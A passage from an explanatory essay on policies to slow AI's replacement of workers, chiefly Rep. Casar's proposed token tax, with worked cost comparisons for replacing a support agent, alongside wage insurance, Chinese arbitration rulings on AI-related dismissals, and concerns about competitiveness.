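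The bill has not come to a vote. The House referred it to two committees on August 6 (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026), and PRIA lists three cosponsors, all Democrats. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, Casar will have to reintroduce it. The token tax would not stop laboratories from building stronger models, but Casar also wants to pause advanced AI development temporarily through a separate bill, which he discussed with Fadel (2026) in *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*.

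### What the tax adds to the cost of replacing one employee

Suppose each member of the support team answers 10,000 queries a year. At $5.00 in wages and $0.40 in payroll tax per query, each worker costs the company $54,000 a year. The table compares that with the cost of an AI that does the same work, assuming the AI company passes the whole token tax on to its customer.

| | AI at $5.20 a query | AI at $2.00 a query |
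|---|---|---|
| Cost of the AI per year, before tax | $52,000 | $20,000 |
| Company's saving without a token tax | $2,000 | $34,000 |
| Saving with a 3% tax | $440 | $33,400 |
| Saving with a 10% tax | −$3,200 | $32,000 |
| Tax rate needed to save the job | 3.9% | 170% |

With a 3% tax, the company replaces the agent in both cases. The effect could be even smaller, because many companies buy support systems from a software firm that spends only part of its price on tokens. If tokens make up a fifth of the $20,000 and the tax applies only to them, the tax is $120 a year.

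The tax would therefore mainly raise money, and not much for each job lost. An AI that replaces one agent at $2.00 a query would bring in $600 a year in tax. If a public job with benefits costs $70,000 a year, the government needs the tax from about 117 replaced agents to fund one. The government would also tax uses of AI that replace nobody, so it could fund more jobs than this ratio implies. But 100,000 such jobs would cost $7 billion a year, and a 3% tax raises that much only if taxable AI sales reach $233 billion a year.

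Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if AI turns out not to replace millions of jobs. That isn't quite right, because the tax depends on AI sales. If AI sold well as an assistant and nobody lost a job, the government would still collect the tax.

Casar also says the tax would save jobs by helping to cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate. In the example, payroll tax is 8% of wages, so canceling the tax break would take an 8% tax on the AI, and a 3% tax would cancel only part of it. Replacing the $4,000 in payroll tax that the government loses with each agent would take a 20% tax, because the AI costs less than the worker.

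### Gates, Rajan and the Brookings "brakes"

Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots in an August 2026 essay, partly because employers pay payroll tax on people but can write off machines. He said this would "slow the rush away from human labor a little" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He would spend the revenue on retraining and more help for people who lose work. When Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Gates now answers that society will be rich enough to afford a little inefficiency to keep people employed.

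How much inefficiency the tax causes depends on which jobs it saves. When the AI costs $2.00 a query, each job saved uses an extra $30,000 of resources a year, which is hard to call a little inefficiency. Gates's defense works for a tax that changes decisions only where the AI and the worker cost nearly the same.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company was willing to pay a 10% token tax, a higher rate than Casar's. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer questions about whether they support the proposed taxes.

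Raghuram Rajan would set the rate low and raise it gradually, to avoid slowing the spread of AI. In most of the models that justify a temporary automation tax, the best rate starts at its highest and falls as workers adapt. Rajan's order makes sense for a different reason, which is that nobody yet knows how companies will respond to the tax.

In his Chicago Booth Review article, Rajan also suggests a tax credit for training workers. A company could claim a third of the credit for each year the worker stays employed, even with another firm, so a $3,000 credit would be worth $1,000 a year. Rajan says the government could let companies use the credit only against their token tax. In that case a 3% tax would be too low, because the AI that replaced one agent generates only $600 of tax to offset.

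Simon Johnson, with Acemoglu and Autor, would tax labor and automation equally, which does not require anyone to count tokens.

The Brookings framework's "brakes" are meant to slow the automation of jobs while the use of AI continues to grow. They include an Illinois law that prohibits using AI in place of community college teachers, and proposals that employers assess the effects on workers before AI changes the core of a job. Other bills would stop employers from making people train AI on their own voice, likeness or art. A token tax doesn't fit this definition well, because it would also tax AI that helps workers, such as an assistant for a support team.

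New York legislators have proposed charging companies that replace workers, or denying them subsidies. Of the 34 taxes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), only four are automation taxes that employers would pay, including a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Most of the 34 fall under data centers, chips, data, AI companies or general tax reform. The automation taxes target the replacement of workers more precisely than a token tax does, but officials can detect a layoff much more easily than a company's decision not to hire a 22-year-old.

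### Problems with counting tokens

The number of tokens an AI system uses is a poor measure of the value of its work or the jobs it displaces. A system can use a few hundred tokens to settle a legal question that would have taken a lawyer an afternoon, and millions to write meeting summaries that nobody reads. The count also depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Two people who ask for the same thing in English and Greek can be billed for different numbers of tokens.

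Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, defend token taxes as a subject for research and propose different rates for different languages and families of models. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations. They argue that if a company halves the computing needed to write a website's code, a computing tax would also halve, but a token tax would stay the same, as would the amount of work the AI displaces.

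That holds only for a fixed fee per token. Irwin and colleagues, like Casar, propose a tax set as a percentage of the price, and competition tends to lower the price when computing gets cheaper. If the AI's price fell from $2.00 to $0.20 a query, a 3% tax would bring in $60 per replaced agent instead of $600, just as replacement became more attractive.

A fixed fee, by contrast, becomes a larger share of the bill as token prices fall. A fee of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to the bill when a million tokens cost $10, and doubles it when they cost $1. It would fall hardest on cheap uses and on models that generate many tokens before answering.

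A fixed fee also relies on the AI company's own count, since customers and auditors usually cannot see every token a model uses. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the numbers. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They acknowledge that the first two checks cannot yet be done reliably. Casar's charge on sales avoids much of this work because invoices are enough for ordinary transactions, though officials would still have to value free and internal use.

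Companies that run their own models have no token invoices. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding these companies by registering and monitoring advanced chips, but that would require extensive surveillance to collect a small tax. Casar's rule for open-weight models would be even harder to apply, because it requires judging whether a company used AI to cut workforce costs. A company could say that its workers left voluntarily and that the AI only helps those who remain.

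At 3%, few companies would run their own servers to avoid a token tax, because the $600 a year saved per replaced agent would not cover the servers and the engineers to run them. At 170%, the rate that would save the job, avoiding the tax would be worth $34,000 per agent, and almost any company would try. Raising the tax enough to slow the replacement of workers would therefore make it hard to collect.

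### Taxing consumers instead of employers

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, accept token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses, because a tax on business use accumulates from one stage of production to the next. Suppose one company uses AI to design a part, a second to plan its production and a third to sell it. If AI were the whole cost at each stage and each stage paid 3%, the final price would rise by 9.3%. A single company that did all three would pay only 3%, so the tax would favor large companies for no good reason.

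They base their advice on two possible stages of AI. In the first, which may have begun, AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. At this stage, governments should rely more on taxing consumption and avoid taxing robots or data centers, since such taxes would discourage investment. In the second stage, AI systems would use a growing share of resources to expand themselves, for example by building power plants and more data centers. Little would reach people as wages or goods, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' accumulation of resources directly.

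The need for new revenue follows from a formula that Irwin and colleagues take from Korinek and Lockwood's technical work. Taxes on labor can raise at most *s* / (1 + *e* × *s*) as a share of GDP, where *s* is the labor share and *e* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With *e* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when labor earns 60% of income, but only 18% when labor earns 20%. Actual taxes are well below these limits, so the formula describes the eventual problem but can't be used to predict when it will begin.

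Exempting businesses from a token tax makes sense for raising revenue, but it means the tax doesn't discourage them from replacing workers. A company that replaces its support team with AI is a business customer, so it would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues present their token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favoring AI over human workers. But they adopt the same exemption, so their tax cannot do this for the employers it exempts.

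Casar's tax does reach employers. When an interviewer pointed out that many economists consider a tax on business inputs less efficient than a higher corporate tax, he replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while profits might have nothing to do with AI. It also helps his case that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Ramzanali notes, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, although their customers may profit from replacing workers.

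Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings are skeptical of any special AI tax. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, they expect it to slow adoption without raising enough to solve the government's budget problems, and would rather tax income from capital more broadly. Their warning about slower adoption looks too strong at Casar's starting rates.

### Insuring the worker instead of the job

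The economist Robert Litan has argued for decades that governments should insure workers against the losses of being displaced by technology instead of delaying the technology. In 2001, he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance that would pay displaced workers half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years, capped at $10,000 a year. Payments would begin only when the person took a new job, which would give people a reason to accept work sooner and let employers judge whether someone new to a trade is worth training.

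If a support agent who earned $50,000 finds a job at $38,000, the insurance pays $6,000 a year, or $12,000 in all. The company saves $34,000 a year by using the AI at $2.00 a query. A single $12,000 charge would cover the insurance and use up about a third of the first year's saving, so the company would still make the switch. The 3% token tax would take 20 years to raise $12,000 from the same replacement.

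A later federal program paid wage insurance to people over 50 who had lost jobs to trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. This is better evidence than exists for any token tax, but it comes from older workers who still had jobs to move to. If AI made most office work scarce at once, wage insurance would help far fewer people, because it pays only those who find a new job.

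Senator Ron Wyden proposed a bill in October 2026 that would cover longer job searches by doubling the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a bill that would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a fund for workers and communities.

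Insurance for people who lose jobs doesn't cover those who never had one, and young people have had the most trouble so far. It also replaces income without giving workers any power to refuse an employer's or a government's demands. A more generous payment will not satisfy people who want to slow AI so that workers have that power.

### What Chinese tribunals have forbidden

Instead of taxing AI, a country can make it harder to dismiss the people AI replaces. In December 2025, Beijing's labor bureau publicized an arbitration case about a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand for a technology company. The company automated this work with AI, closed his department and dismissed him. It cited a clause in China's Labor Contract Law that allows dismissal when a "major change in objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to carry out.

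The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that the clause covers events an employer cannot control, such as a natural disaster or a relocation forced by government policy. The company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not pass the risk on to Liu.

A court in Hangzhou publicized a similar decision in the spring of 2026. A man surnamed Zhou, who checked the quality of AI models' answers, earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,600) a month. When AI took over much of his work, his employer offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him after he refused. The court held that the lower cost of AI did not make his contract impossible to carry out, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

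These decisions are much narrower than the ban on replacing workers with AI that some headlines described. An employer may not use this clause to dismiss someone just because AI can do the job. It may still adopt the AI, stop hiring, move people to comparable work, or pay them to leave if they agree. Officials publicize such cases as guidance, but Chinese courts are not strictly bound by them.

The law lists major technological innovation as a reason for mass layoffs, defined as those affecting at least 20 people or 10% of the staff. The employer must first try to change the workers' contracts, then consult the workers or their union and report its plan to the authorities. A company may therefore have a clearer legal route to replacing a support team of fifty than to replacing a single support worker.

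Normal severance is one month's pay for each year worked. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully generally owes twice that, unless the worker asks for the job back and can still do it. An agent who earns $50,000 a year and has worked for six years would normally receive $25,000, or $50,000 if the dismissal was unlawful. If AI costs $2.00 a query, the company recovers the $50,000 in about 18 months. At $5.20 a query, it would take 25 years. The rule works much like a one-time automation tax paid directly to the worker. It stops so-so automation and briefly delays automation that saves a lot of money.

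### Job protection can encourage machines

The cost of dismissing people also affects whether companies hire them. An employer that expects AI to do a job in three years will hesitate to recruit someone it must later pay to leave. It can buy the software now or use temporary staff instead. Protecting current workers may therefore make it harder for others to find their first job.

David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied American states whose courts had made it easier to sue over unfair dismissal. Afterward, fewer people moved in and out of jobs, and factories used more capital per worker but became less efficient overall. But employment grew strongly, which the theory does not predict. They called their findings tentative.

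Research on Europe gives another reason to doubt that dismissal rules slow automation. Andrea Manera and Michele Uccioli studied countries that loosened the protection of temporary workers between 2000 and 2016. Innovative firms there became more likely to introduce new products and less likely to concentrate on processes that cut labor costs. Strict rules can evidently push companies toward saving labor, at least when the rules make short-term employment expensive.

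But companies may also avoid risky technology if they can't easily cut staff when it fails. Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind found that risky, innovative industries were smaller in countries with stricter dismissal rules. The two results are consistent if strict rules discourage companies from experimenting with uncertain new businesses but encourage them to use machines that do a familiar job with fewer people. Such rules would then work against a government that wants companies to use AI for new products and keep their workers.

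None of these studies covers current AI, but they do show that a country can have strict dismissal rules and still automate heavily. In 2023, Germany had 429 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers and the United States had 295, although American employers can dismiss most people without giving a reason. China, whose dismissal law is also stricter than that of the United States, installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Job protection did not prevent automation in either country, but the comparison doesn't show that it caused automation, because Germany's large car industry and China's subsidies explain much of the robot use.

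### Would a country that slows fall behind?

People who say a country will fall behind may mean that it will produce less, that its companies will lose customers to foreign competitors, or that its military will weaken. Policies that slow the replacement of workers affect each of these differently.

Slowing the replacement of workers by AI can reduce a country's output even if it has no foreign rivals. About 2.8 million Americans work as customer service representatives. Suppose AI could replace half of them and each replacement saved $30,000 of resources a year, as in the example at $2.00 a query. Preventing those replacements would cost the country $42 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of GDP. This assumes that the 1.4 million people replaced would find other work worth as much as their old pay. If many of them stayed unemployed, keeping them in their jobs would cost the country less,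 and possibly nothing. Slowing replacement in all office work would cost many times more.

A firm can lose market share to a foreign competitor only if that competitor can serve the same customers. An insurer that spends 2% of its budget on customer support would cut its total costs by about 1.3% if it replaced human answers at $5.40 each with AI answers at $2.00, and it could survive without doing so. A call center that sells only support and keeps its human workers would charge 2.7 times as much as a rival with AI and would soon have no customers.

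The work most easily lost in this way is work that people can deliver over the internet, such as support, programming, translation and bookkeeping. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2009 that companies could move 22% to 29% of American jobs abroad. Nurses, cleaners, bus drivers and police officers have to be where the public is. The jobs that can move are often the ones language models do best, because moving a job and automating it both depend on the work arriving and leaving as text or data. This overlap makes replacement harder to slow, since a rule that applied only to employers in Texas would mostly send such work elsewhere.

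A government can reduce the incentive to move work abroad by basing its rules on where the customer is. If a state requires a person to make every decision to deny a health insurance claim, an insurer has to follow that rule for patients in the state, wherever its staff work. A token tax based on where people use the AI works the same way, so a company can't avoid it by moving a data center to another country. Leddy reports the Tax Foundation's warning that investment could move overseas, but that warning is about American data centers losing tax breaks and applies much less to this kind of token tax.

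Rules based on the customer do not help exporters. A programming firm that has to keep its people, or pay tax on every token, competes abroad with firms that don't. Value-added taxes solve this problem by exempting exports and taxing imports. One expert interviewed in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* thinks any AI excise tax would hurt innovation and competitiveness, and favors extending value-added taxes to more digital services instead. That would protect exporters, but it would not discourage businesses from replacing workers, because they normally get back the value-added tax they pay on purchases.

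Small countries also have to worry about retaliation from larger ones. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because most of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes and suggest that countries act in groups. Such pressure can make a government abandon a tax even if the tax does the economy no harm.

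Military strength depends on more specific things, such as advanced models, chips, drones, secure software and the capacity to build weapons quickly. Keeping people in customer support does little to weaken these, except by reducing AI companies' revenue, and a 3% tax would cost those companies little. A government can also exempt the armed forces and their suppliers. PRIA says Casar's bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

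The military objection is much stronger against slowing the replacement of workers in shipyards, ammunition plants and cybersecurity, where skilled workers may already be scarce and a rival could exploit a delay of even a year. It is also a serious objection to pausing the development of advanced AI in one country alone, which is the subject of Casar's other bill.
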